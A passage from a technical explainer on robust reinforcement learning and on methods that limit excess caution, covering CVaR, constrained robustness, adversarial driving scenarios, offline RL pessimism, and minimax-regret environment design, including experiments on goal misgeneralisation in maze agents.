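
A coupled set can still make a policy too cautious if it contains conditions that are possible but extremely rare. The max-min objective depends only on the lowest return in the set, so a condition that occurs once in a century can determine the policy's everyday behaviour.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) replaces the single worst case with the average over the worst fraction of cases. The designers choose the fraction. At 100 per cent, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as the fraction shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case.

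In the earlier delivery example, hostile runs make up 1 per cent of deliveries and disturbed runs 9 per cent, so together they are the worst 10 per cent for all three policies. The Fast policy returns 0 in the hostile runs and 60 in the disturbed ones, so its CVaR is (0.01 × 0 + 0.09 × 60) / 0.10 = 54.

| Criterion | Fast | Careful | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 95.4 | 59.35 | 87.6 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 54 | 53.5 | 66 |
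| Average of the worst 1% | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Half the average plus half the lowest return | 47.7 | 49.7 | 58.8 |

Mixed has the highest CVaR for any fraction between about 1.7 and 22 per cent. Careful has the highest below that range, and Fast has the highest above it. The range is wide, so the designers don't need to choose the fraction precisely here, although a small change might matter more in other problems.

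CVaR is also a worst-case objective over a limited set of probabilities. For a fraction $\beta$, it equals

$$\min_{q} \sum_m q(m)\,J(\pi,m) \quad \text{with} \quad q(m) \le \frac{p(m)}{\beta} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_m q(m)=1$$

The adversary picks new probabilities $q$ for the scenarios but can't multiply any of the original ones by more than $1/\beta$. With $\beta$ at 10 per cent, it can raise the hostile share from 1 per cent to at most 10 per cent. Designers who think their estimate of that share could be up to ten times too low therefore have a reason to set $\beta$ at 10 per cent. They still need the estimate, though, which they wouldn't under the pure worst-case rule.

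The calculation above averages the returns within each scenario before comparing scenarios. Designers can instead apply CVaR to individual episodes. If Fast's average return of 60 in disturbed conditions came from a mix of perfect runs and total failures, CVaR over episodes would count the failures, while CVaR over scenarios would use only the average. Either way, learning is slow when the fraction is small, because few episodes count towards the objective. At 1 per cent, only 100 episodes in a batch of 10,000 do.

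Soft-robust objectives count every environment in the set but give extra weight to the bad ones. The name covers several formulas, and a simple one gives weight $1-w$ to the average return and $w$ to the lowest. With equal weights, Mixed again scores highest. All three policies do worst in the hostile scenario, so here this weighting has the same effect as raising the share of hostile runs. In other versions, the adversary can choose any environment but incurs a penalty for moving away from the nominal one, so it chooses an extreme environment only when doing so lowers the return by more than the penalty.

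### Setting a floor under the worst case

Designers may find it easier to set the lowest worst-case return they can accept than to choose a weight. They can then maximise the nominal return subject to that minimum. If the delivery policy must return at least 25 in the worst case, Mixed is the best of the three. If the minimum is 35, only Careful qualifies. A policy that meets the minimum gains nothing from further caution, so training can concentrate on routine performance.

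Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to false observations. Many existing methods add a robustness penalty to the ordinary training objective, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that stays fixed. Designers usually find the weight by trying many values. Too low a weight leaves the policy fragile, and too high a weight makes it sacrifice more routine performance than it needs to. Andam and colleagues let training adjust the weight. Their main version goes like this:

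1. Choose a tolerance, for example that attacks may reduce the return by at most 20 per cent.
2. Run the current policy without attacks and estimate an upper limit on how much an attack could reduce its return.
3. Update the policy to raise its nominal return minus $\lambda$ times that estimate.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if the estimated loss exceeds the tolerance, lower it if not, and go back to step 2.

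The estimate in step 2 doesn't require a trained attacker. It comes from a bound on the gap between the nominal return $J(\pi)$ and the return under the worst attack, $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\text{wc}})\bigr]$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, and $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total-variation distance between the action probabilities with and without the attack. The gap is small if the policy's actions hardly change when its observations change slightly.

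This bound is very loose. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the fraction equals 20,000, while the two returns can't differ by more than 200. An average shift of just 1 per cent in the action probabilities gives a bound of 200, which is no tighter than that limit. To meet a 20 per cent tolerance under this bound, a policy would have to react so little to its observations that the constraint would itself make it too cautious. Andam and colleagues therefore rescale the penalty's effect on each policy update to match that of the return, and leave out some terms of the bound. They acknowledge that the final policy may violate the constraint.

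They tested several versions on simulated robots, using as many trained attackers per policy as in their earlier comparison. SA is a fixed penalty on changes in the policy's actions, and Radial also accounts for how harmful the changed actions would be. RaC ("robustness as a constraint") marks the versions with an adjustable weight. Each cell gives the reward without attacks, then the lowest reward across three families of attack.

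| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA, fixed weight | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| Radial and SA, fixed weights | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

On the two-legged walker, RaC-SA earned 6 per cent less routine reward than the fixed-weight method, but its lowest reward was almost ten times as high. On the same task, RaC-Radial improved on both the routine and the lowest reward of its fixed-weight counterpart. On the one-legged hopper, however, RaC-SA lost more than a third of the routine reward and gained no protection. On the half-cheetah, RaC-Radial had the highest routine reward in the table but the lowest reward under attack. Some results varied widely, with standard deviations above 1,000 on the walker.

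The tolerance didn't reliably control how much reward the policies lost. RaC-Radial's hopper policy, trained with a tolerance of 20 per cent, lost 43 per cent under the strongest attacks. RaC-SA's half-cheetah policy, trained with a tolerance of 50 per cent, lost 4 per cent. A stricter tolerance could make a policy less robust. Against one family of attacks on the half-cheetah, RaC-Radial scored 4,680 with a tolerance of 20 per cent and 888 with 10 per cent. Designers who use these methods don't have to search for a weight, but they still have to search for a tolerance and attack the finished policy to measure how low its reward can fall.

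The study also helps explain why WocaR-RL did so badly in the earlier retest by Andam and colleagues, which had left out its penalty for changing actions. Adding the SA penalty raised its lowest reward on the half-cheetah from −89 to 4,397. The penalty alone achieved 3,796, so on that robot it seems to contribute more than the worst-attack critic.

### Attacks that leave something to learn

Caution can come from the training process as well as from the objective. If the adversary is too strong, the policy never succeeds during training, so it has no successes to learn from.

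An attack of fixed strength can be too weak in one place and too strong in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. On open ground, an adversary can hide most of what a robot observes and the robot can still recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes the robot fall, whatever it has learned. If there is a detour, attacks near the bridge can usefully teach the robot to take it, but if the bridge is the only way to the goal, they teach the robot that the goal is out of reach.

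Their remedy is to adjust the strength of the attack to the state. Let $Q_{\text{nom}}(s,a)$ be the best return achievable after action $a$ in state $s$ without attacks, and $Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a)$ the best return achievable against the strongest permitted attacks. An attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it could still earn at least

$$Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(Q_{\text{nom}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\bigr)$$

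for every state and action. If the robot can earn 100 without attacks and 20 under the worst of them, and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the adversary has to leave 44 within reach. At $\alpha = 0$ any permitted attack is allowed, and at $\alpha = 1$ the adversary can't reduce the achievable return at all.

The robot's choices then depend on a weighted average of nominal and worst-case value, much like a soft-robust objective. Suppose the bridge is worth 10 without attacks and the detour 8. The robot prefers the detour only if its worst case is better than the bridge's by more than about 3 when $\alpha$ is 0.6, or about 0.9 when $\alpha$ is 0.3.

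Schott and colleagues illustrate this on a grid with one rewarding goal and several cells that end the episode with a penalty. Ordinary value iteration finds a path to the goal. With robust value iteration and a fairly large uncertainty set, the agent avoids the path and never reaches the goal. The version with $\alpha = 0.3$ reaches it while still allowing for uncertain transitions.

Reward-preserving attacks can also remove too much caution. If the uncertainty set is so large that the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, the nominal values alone determine the ranking of actions. The best policy is then the same as without attacks, so the robot crosses the bridge even when a safe detour would reduce its nominal reward only slightly. Designers therefore still have to choose a sensible radius for the uncertainty set.

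For neural networks, nobody can compute the two $Q$ values exactly, so Schott and colleagues train other networks to estimate the return after attacks of different sizes. At each step, the method evaluates 40 sizes and finds the largest that should still allow enough return. It then draws a size at random, usually below that limit, so that the networks are also trained on weaker and occasionally stronger attacks. The estimates are for a slightly older copy of the policy, since the best adapted policy is unknown. The formal guarantee doesn't apply to this version.

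They tested the method on a half-cheetah that had already learned to run, training it for 30 million more steps under false observations. Policies trained with a constant attack size did well against that size and poorly against much larger or smaller ones. Random sizes gave broader protection. The reward-preserving attacks did better still, both without attacks and at every attack size tested, and $\alpha = 0.6$ gave the best results. These results come from one simulated robot, with three training runs per setting. For attacks on the dynamics, such as a slippery bridge, the only evidence comes from the small grid.

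### Scenarios that an expert can solve

Driving simulators have a similar problem with adversarial traffic. A program that searches for the most dangerous behaviour of a nearby car will sometimes find one that nobody could survive, such as a swerve into the agent's side from the next lane. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, argue that training on such scenarios pushes a policy towards overly cautious driving and can make training collapse.

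Their method, AlignADV, therefore restricts the adversary to scenarios that some driver could handle. Mei and colleagues can't test every possible driver, so they use a rule-based expert that knows exactly where the other vehicles will go. The method has five main steps:

1. Take a recorded traffic scene and generate 32 possible paths for a vehicle near the agent.
2. Let the expert drive in each version. A version is solvable if the expert avoids a collision and covers at least 85 per cent of the route.
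3. Pair solvable paths with unsolvable ones, and train the generator to prefer the solvable path in each pair.
4. During training, predict how likely the current policy is to fail in each scenario, using its actions in a standard set of 149 traffic situations along with its responses to the scenario itself.
5. Choose scenarios in proportion to the predicted chance of failure, and keep adding new adversarial ones.

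Step 3 reduced the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20, out of about 15,000. The solvable ones remained dangerous, with vehicles coming within 0.58 seconds of a collision on average, the same as before.

Mei and colleagues then trained driving policies on 382 scenes from Waymo recordings and tested them on 98 others, with both recorded and adversarial traffic.

| Training scenarios | Crashes, normal traffic | Route covered, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route covered, adversarial traffic |
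|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% | 65.77% |
| Any adversarial traffic | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% | 67.68% |
| Solvable adversarial traffic, chosen at random | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 70.10% |
| Solvable, chosen by predicted failure (AlignADV) | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% | 71.66% |

The full method crashed about a quarter less often in normal traffic than unrestricted adversarial training, and it took 41 per cent fewer steps to bring the crash rate below 16 per cent. It also covered more of the route, so it didn't avoid crashes simply by driving less.

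Removing the unsolvable scenarios accounts for only part of this gain. On its own, it lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.2 percentage points, which is less than the variation between training runs. Most of the improvement came from choosing scenarios by the policy's current weaknesses. A fixed ranking by difficulty gave almost the same crash rate as random choice (14.70 per cent) and reduced the share of the route covered. Unrestricted adversarial training also did better than recorded traffic on all four measures, so in this study the unsolvable scenarios slowed learning more than they made the policy too cautious. Only about 4 per cent of the original candidates were unsolvable, although an adversary that picks the most damaging of 32 candidates would probably use them more often. A generator that produces more unsolvable scenarios could do much more harm.

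The expert is also an imperfect test of whether a scenario can be solved. It uses information about the future, so it can solve scenarios that a driver relying on sensors couldn't. It also follows fixed rules, so it can fail where a better driver would succeed, and AlignADV would then steer its generator away from useful practice. Training on the scenarios with the largest regret is another way to discount impossible ones, since regret is zero where every policy fails.

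### Pessimism about actions that nobody tried

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. This is useful where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive. The usual offline methods are also cautious, but for a different reason.

Suppose the delivery company has a year of recordings from robots driven by human operators, who never used a certain alley. A network trained on the recordings still assigns the alley some value, which may be far too high or far too low. Since the policy selects the option with the highest value, it tends to select overestimates. An agent that could practise would try the alley and correct the error, but an offline agent can't. Most offline methods therefore penalise actions that are missing from the data, or prevent the policy from planning far beyond it.

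*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) explains how this matches the worst-case objective. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of environments consistent with the recordings. Conservative methods in effect use the max-min objective, or a softened version of it, with $\mathcal{M}$ as the uncertainty set. The recordings restrict what can happen after familiar actions, but for an action nobody took, $\mathcal{M}$ includes environments in which it is disastrous. The minimum selects one of those, so the policy keeps to what the operators did. The less the recordings cover, the larger the set and the more cautious the policy.

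The alternative is to average over the plausible environments:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P(m \mid \text{data})}\bigl[J(\pi,m)\bigr]$$

$P(m \mid \text{data})$ is the probability of each environment given the recordings. This is close to domain randomisation, except that the range of environments comes from data. The policy also has a memory, so it can infer which environment it is in from what happens during deployment.

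Ni and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a machine that has two levers. The recorded data cover only the first lever, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. The agent gets 100 pulls. For illustration, suppose the second lever is equally likely to give that reward 90 or 10 per cent of the time. An agent that always pulls the first lever earns 50 on average. One that tries the second lever ten times, then keeps to whichever looks better, earns about 90 if the second lever is good and 46 if it is bad, or 68 on average. An agent following the worst-case rule compares 50 with 46 and never tries the second lever, so it gives up a possible gain of 40 to avoid a possible loss of 4.

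In the paper's experiment, a strong enough penalty kept the agent on the first lever no matter how good the second lever was. An agent without a penalty did slightly worse than the penalised agent when the first lever was better, and much better when the second was.

An agent choosing between two levers loses little by trying one and can go back to the other, but a robot that tries an unfamiliar manoeuvre beside a road may not get a second chance. The averaging objective can account for this danger only if the plausible environments include the accident, and recordings from careful operators may contain no accidents.

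### Dropping the penalty

Removing the penalty brings back the overestimated values that it was meant to control. Ni and colleagues found another way to limit them in their method, Neubay:

1. Train 100 networks on the recordings to predict the next state and reward. Their disagreements show where the data leaves room for doubt.
2. Start from a recorded moment, pick one of the networks, and let the policy act inside it as if it were the real environment.
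3. Stop when the networks disagree about the next step more than they do anywhere in the recordings.
4. Train the policy on a mixture of recorded and imagined experience, with no penalty for unfamiliar actions.

Earlier methods usually limited imagined episodes to a few steps because prediction errors accumulate, but in Neubay they often run for hundreds. The value of an action is the sum of the imagined rewards plus an estimate of the rewards after the episode stops, and this estimate tends to be too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, its weight falls from 95 per cent after 5 steps to 5 per cent after 300.

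When Ni and colleagues shortened the episodes by stopping them at a much lower level of disagreement, the average score on 12 datasets of simulated running and hopping fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values rose far above the policies' actual returns. The method therefore needs a world model that stays accurate for hundreds of steps. Without a penalty, Neubay came close to the best conservative method on the same datasets (80.1 against 83.6), but it did far worse on maze navigation (28.8 against 64.9).

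Neubay's results depended on the recordings. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies, 5 of 7 from moderately good policies that had tried a fair variety of actions, and only 3 of 15 from moderately good policies with repetitive behaviour. This partly fits the lever example, in which an agent gains from trying new actions when the recorded ones are poor. When the recorded behaviour is repetitive, the networks have too little data to predict what a new action would do.

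Ni and colleagues also put the penalty back into Neubay and changed nothing else. On the 12 running and hopping datasets, a small penalty barely changed the average score, and the largest one lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. Heavy penalties clearly reduced the score on six of eight low-quality datasets, but on one set of hopper recordings a penalty raised it from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues tuned Neubay's other settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as is common on these benchmarks. Designers who can't test there would have to judge from the recordings alone how much pessimism they need.

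## Does minimising regret protect against rare failures without excess caution?

Most remedies for excess caution require designers to tune a parameter, such as a tolerance, a tail fraction or the size of a penalty. Minimising the largest regret, or shortfall from the best achievable return, has no such parameter. In maze experiments, training for low regret has prevented rare failures that domain randomisation missed, with little sign that it worsened routine performance. The main weakness of this approach is that regret is hard to measure.

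### Why the adversary shouldn't minimise the return

An adversary that designs mazes to lower the agent's return can do so most easily by walling off the goal. The agent then has nothing to learn from, and the adversary gains nothing from other designs. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that about 18 per cent of their ordinary random mazes had an unreachable goal. When the adversary collected mazes with low returns, the share rose to around 80 per cent in most runs, and the agents failed even in ordinary mazes.

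Dennis and colleagues saw much the same in 2020 with a simulated hopper. They gradually raised the limit on the adversary's forces, and once the limit reached its maximum, the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

The minimax regret objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{m}\Bigl[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',m)-J(\pi,m)\Bigr]$$

The bracket is the regret of policy $\pi$ in scenario $m$, where $\pi'$ can be any policy. In a walled-off maze both terms are 0, so an adversary seeking high regret has to find mazes that some other policy could solve.

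Dennis and colleagues proved that if successes and failures have clearly separate returns, and some policy succeeds in every solvable scenario, then any policy that minimises maximum regret does too. Suppose successes return 80 to 100 and failures return 0 to 20. A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible has a regret of at most 20 in any scenario. A policy that fails in even one solvable scenario has a regret of at least 60 there, so it can't have the smallest maximum regret. The argument holds whenever the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the range within each group.

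If the agent can tell which scenario it is in, a policy that acts optimally in each one has zero regret everywhere and the highest average return. Minimising regret conflicts with maximising average return when no single policy is best in every scenario, as with the three delivery policies in the opening table. Minimax regret ignores how likely each scenario is, so a very rare one can then determine how the policy behaves in ordinary conditions, as it can under the max-min objective.

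### A second agent to estimate regret

Nobody knows in advance the best achievable return in a newly built maze. PAIRED (protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design), the method Dennis and colleagues proposed, estimates it with a second agent. The protagonist is the policy the designers want to use, and the antagonist is its rival. Training goes as follows:

1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the start, then the goal, then one block at a time.
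2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. Estimate regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Update the protagonist to lower this estimate, and the antagonist and adversary to raise it. Then go back to step 1.

If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary gains most from the easiest mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist masters these, the adversary has to build harder ones. In the 2020 experiments, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at one hand-designed labyrinth and 18 per cent at another difficult maze. Agents trained against a return-minimising adversary succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts at the labyrinth and none at the other maze, and agents trained with domain randomisation never solved either.

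If training reaches an equilibrium in which the antagonist and adversary can't do better even by changing their strategies together, the protagonist has the smallest possible maximum regret. As with RARL, training isn't guaranteed to reach this equilibrium. The regret estimate also depends on the antagonist's skill, because a solvable maze appears to have no regret if neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can solve it. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that in a car-racing task, the adversary often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

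### Replaying and editing scenarios

Prioritised level replay (PLR) doesn't train an adversary network. It generates scenarios at random and stores the ones where the agent's regret seems high. The version developed by Jiang and colleagues, robust PLR, repeats these steps:

1. Choose at random, with fixed odds, whether to explore or replay.
2. When exploring, generate a scenario, run the policy in it and estimate the regret, but don't train on the result.
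3. When replaying, pick a stored scenario, favouring those with high regret or no recent use. Train on it and update its estimate.
4. Keep only the scenarios with the highest estimates, up to a fixed number.

The original PLR also trained on the random scenarios. Jiang and colleagues proved that leaving them out gives a stronger guarantee, even though the policy trains on less data. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $p$ of episodes comes from replay. At equilibrium, even with exact regret scores, the original method's maximum regret can exceed the smallest possible by up to $2(1-p)$, an excess that Robust PLR removes. This limit is 0.2 when $p$ is 0.9, but it is 1 when $p$ is 0.5, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

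PLR has no antagonist, so it estimates regret in other ways. One estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, takes the highest return the agent has achieved in the scenario and subtracts the return its value network predicts. Another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which the agent did better than the network predicted.

ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) adds an editing step to PLR. After training on a stored scenario, it makes random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the start, and stores the new version if its estimated regret is high enough. ACCEL can therefore build many difficult mazes from one, instead of relying on chance to generate each of them as PLR does. MAESTRO extends regret-based training to several agents.

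### Learning the wrong goal

A mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner might learn to find the cheese, or it might learn to go to the corner. Both policies earn almost the same return in training. If the cheese is elsewhere after deployment, a mouse that learned to go to the corner will still navigate the maze well, but it will go to the corner instead of the cheese. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

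Abdel Sadek and colleagues analysed when it can happen. The intended goal is $R$, and the wrong one is the proxy goal. A scenario is revealing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best return under $R$. In every other scenario they consider, all policies that are best for the proxy goal are also best for $R$. Revealing scenarios make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. $J^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is policy $\pi$'s average return under $R$ when scenarios come from distribution $\Lambda$.

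Their first theorem concerns the expected-return objective, with returns between 0 and 1. Real training stops somewhat short of the best policy, so let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall that training accepts. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy $\pi$ satisfies both

$$J^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ge\max_{\pi'}J^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon$$

$$J^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})<\max_{\pi'}J^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\beta C$$

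and is also the best possible policy for the proxy goal in deployment. Suppose 1 per cent of training mazes are revealing, all deployment mazes are, and $C$ is 0.8. Ignoring the cheese costs at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.8 in deployment. The theorem proves that such a policy can pass as nearly optimal, but it doesn't predict how often training will produce one.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. Let $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the policy's average regret over $\Lambda$. If

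$$\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\le\min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon$$

then

$$J^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\ge\max_{\pi'}J^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\varepsilon$$

This holds for every deployment distribution over the same scenarios, however rare the revealing scenarios were in the original training distribution. The agent can see which scenario it is in, so some policy is best in all of them and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero therefore has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any such distribution.

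The guarantee holds only if the adversary can generate the scenarios that reveal the failure and the reward is correct in them. If the maze generator never puts cheese outside the corner, or the reward function mistakenly rewards visiting the corner, minimising regret won't teach the mouse to look for cheese. The theorem also assumes that the adversary maximises regret exactly. If it falls slightly short, the bound weakens in proportion to the shortfall.

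The two theorems also use $\varepsilon$ differently. The first uses it to limit the average loss, while the second uses it to limit the regret in every scenario, which is much more demanding. Expected-return training also offers some protection if it comes close enough to the best policy. For example, if 1 per cent of scenarios are revealing, a policy whose average return is within 0.001 of the best can lose at most 0.1 on average in those scenarios.

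### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three maze tasks. They varied the share of revealing mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and for comparison also trained agents with only revealing mazes or none. They then tested the agents in revealing mazes.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Revealing share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
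| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the third task, ordinary mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Revealing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects them all wastes time.

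Below these shares, the agents trained with domain randomisation still did well in ordinary mazes, but in revealing ones they competently pursued the proxy goal. Regret-based training often still worked at 1 per cent or less. In the corner task, every version of PLR and ACCEL succeeded at 1 per cent, and some succeeded at lower shares. In both cheese tasks, all methods kept high returns in ordinary mazes, so regret-based training didn't make the agents noticeably worse at them.

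Each regret method came in two versions. One estimated regret from the best return the agent had ever achieved in a maze, and the other calculated the best possible return exactly. In the keys and chests task, the exact calculation meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collection for each maze. With exact regret, agents trained with ACCEL pursued the right goal in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

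With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in keys and chests. The estimate relied on the agent's best return so far. Chests are scarce in the mazes that reveal the failure, so the agent rarely got a high return there by chance, and the estimated regret was low even when much better returns were possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that ACCEL's ability to make variants of the mazes it selected then hurt its performance.

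The methods' success depended on the share of revealing mazes, although the theorem's guarantee doesn't. PLR can only replay mazes that its generator has produced, and the main version of ACCEL could alter walls and starting positions but couldn't turn an ordinary maze into a revealing one. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or swapped the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL succeeded even with no revealing mazes in the original distribution.

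Some of the difference might have come from too little training, so domain randomisation was also run for up to 1.5 billion steps in the dish task, instead of 200 million. When 1 in 1,000 training mazes was revealing, the policy gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At lower shares, it still did worse than most regret methods did after 200 million steps. Regret training took about twice as long for the same number of training steps, because it also ran the policy in mazes just to score them.

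The results also depended on how the maze was encoded in the agent's input. In the main dish experiments, the input contained the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When it contained each position once, all the methods became fairly resistant to the wrong goal, even when revealing mazes were rare. The 1 per cent threshold for domain randomisation therefore depends partly on how conspicuous the proxy goal is and can't serve as a general rule for how many revealing scenarios to include.

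### What the estimates measure instead

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined the usual regret estimates, maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss, in a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings. They collected 2,500 scenarios spread evenly across the policy's success rates, from 0% to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo scores rose slightly with the success rate, when they should have fallen. Positive value loss was so noisy that scenarios the robot had already mastered often scored as high as useful ones. The researchers suspect that the value network causes these errors, since a robot that sees little of its surroundings can't predict its return well.

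They proposed to stop estimating regret and select scenarios by learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the policy's success rate. Learnability is 0.25 for a scenario the robot solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 10 or 90 per cent of the time, and zero if it always or never succeeds. With the default settings, their method works like this:

1. Run the policy in 5,000 random scenarios and record its success rate in each.
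2. Keep the 1,000 scenarios with the highest learnability.
3. Make 50 training updates, drawing half the scenarios from this set and generating the rest at random. Then go back to step 1.

To test robustness, researchers generated 10,000 random but solvable scenarios, found the ones where each policy did worst, and ran the policy on those again. The methods performed about equally on average across all 10,000, but the learnability method beat PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation on the worst few per cent.

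Another method, which picked scenarios by failure rate from a pool of only solvable ones, matched it. This comes close to using exact regret, so its success suggests that the regret objective was sound and that PLR and ACCEL did poorly because of their estimates of regret. Selection by failure rate did badly when the pool also contained unsolvable scenarios, because the robot always fails in those.

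Learnability has its own drawback when an agent has learned the wrong goal. A mouse that always runs past the cheese has a success rate of zero in mazes that reveal its mistake, so their learnability is zero while their regret is close to its maximum. Selecting mazes by learnability would therefore skip the ones that could correct the mouse, at least until it reached some cheese by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had studied how selecting scenarios this way affects goal misgeneralisation. Learnability also applies only to deterministic tasks that end in either success or failure.

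### Regret that training can't remove

Exact regret can mislead too. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent gets 1 for choosing correctly and −1 otherwise. The best it can do is guess, which earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in both mazes and more training can't reduce it.

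Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where success is worth at most 0.9. Regret there is never more than 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing the T-mazes. The agent may never learn to solve the ordinary mazes, even though its maximum regret is already as low as possible. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

The theorem about wrong goals weakens in the same way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended it to agents that can't see everything, but had to add a term to the permitted loss, equal to the smallest achievable maximum regret minus the smallest achievable regret in deployment. If deployment contains only ordinary mazes that one policy could solve, the term here is 1 − 0 = 1. The guarantee then gives no protection, because it permits a loss of 1 in mazes worth at most 0.9.

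Beukman and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. In some rounds the agent could see which, and in others it had to guess for ten times the reward or penalty. Robust PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on the guessing rounds, and its agent did badly even when it could see the answer. Their remedy, ReMiDi (refining minimax regret distributions), always chose correctly in those rounds and was no worse at guessing. In outline it works as follows:

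1. Train for minimax regret as usual.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the scenarios the adversary chose.
3. Remove those scenarios and train for minimax regret on the rest, changing the agent's behaviour only in other situations.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used all the scenarios, or for a set number of rounds.

In theory, each round preserves the original limit on regret and can lower, but not raise, the largest regret in the remaining scenarios. The method requires checking whether an observed sequence of events could also have happened in an earlier scenario, which is easy in a small game but much harder on a street.

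Beukman and colleagues built their tests to show stagnation, and they acknowledge that it had rarely been a serious problem in earlier benchmarks. In many of those, one policy can do well everywhere. They also point out that crude regret estimates lessen the problem, so stagnation may become more common as the estimates improve.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

The guarantees for PAIRED and PLR apply only if training reaches an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced the adversary with something simpler, a list of probabilities $y_i$, one for each stored scenario $m_i$. Their objective is

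$$\min_\pi\max_y\Bigl[\sum_i y_i\,\text{Regret}(\pi,m_i)+\tau\,\mathcal{H}(y)\Bigr]$$

The entropy bonus $\tau\mathcal{H}(y)$ rewards the adversary for spreading its choices. Without other limits, the adversary's best response weights each scenario in proportion to $e^{\text{Regret}/\tau}$. If $\tau$ is 0.1, a T-maze with a regret of 1 is about 2.7 times as likely as an ordinary maze with a regret of 0.9, so the ordinary maze stays in training. Beukman and colleagues had already argued that such a bonus would help with stagnation, but that training would still waste much of its time on regret it can't reduce.

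Monette and colleagues proved that if the adversary learns much faster than the agent, training will at some point produce a policy that small changes can barely improve, though a large change might still improve it. The proof also assumes a fixed list of scenarios, but the version they used in most tests keeps adding new ones and updates the policy with a different algorithm.

In Minigrid, a standard set of small mazes in which exact regret is available, the method with exact regret did much better in the hardest solvable mazes than all the others, including those that used learnability. In XLand-Minigrid, where the rules of the task also vary, the method clearly beat earlier ones only when it used learnability. Exact regret isn't available there, so learnability was compared with positive value loss, and the result doesn't show that learnability is better than exact regret. The convergence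 proof doesn't cover learnability, because the adversary's gain no longer equals the agent's loss when the method uses it.

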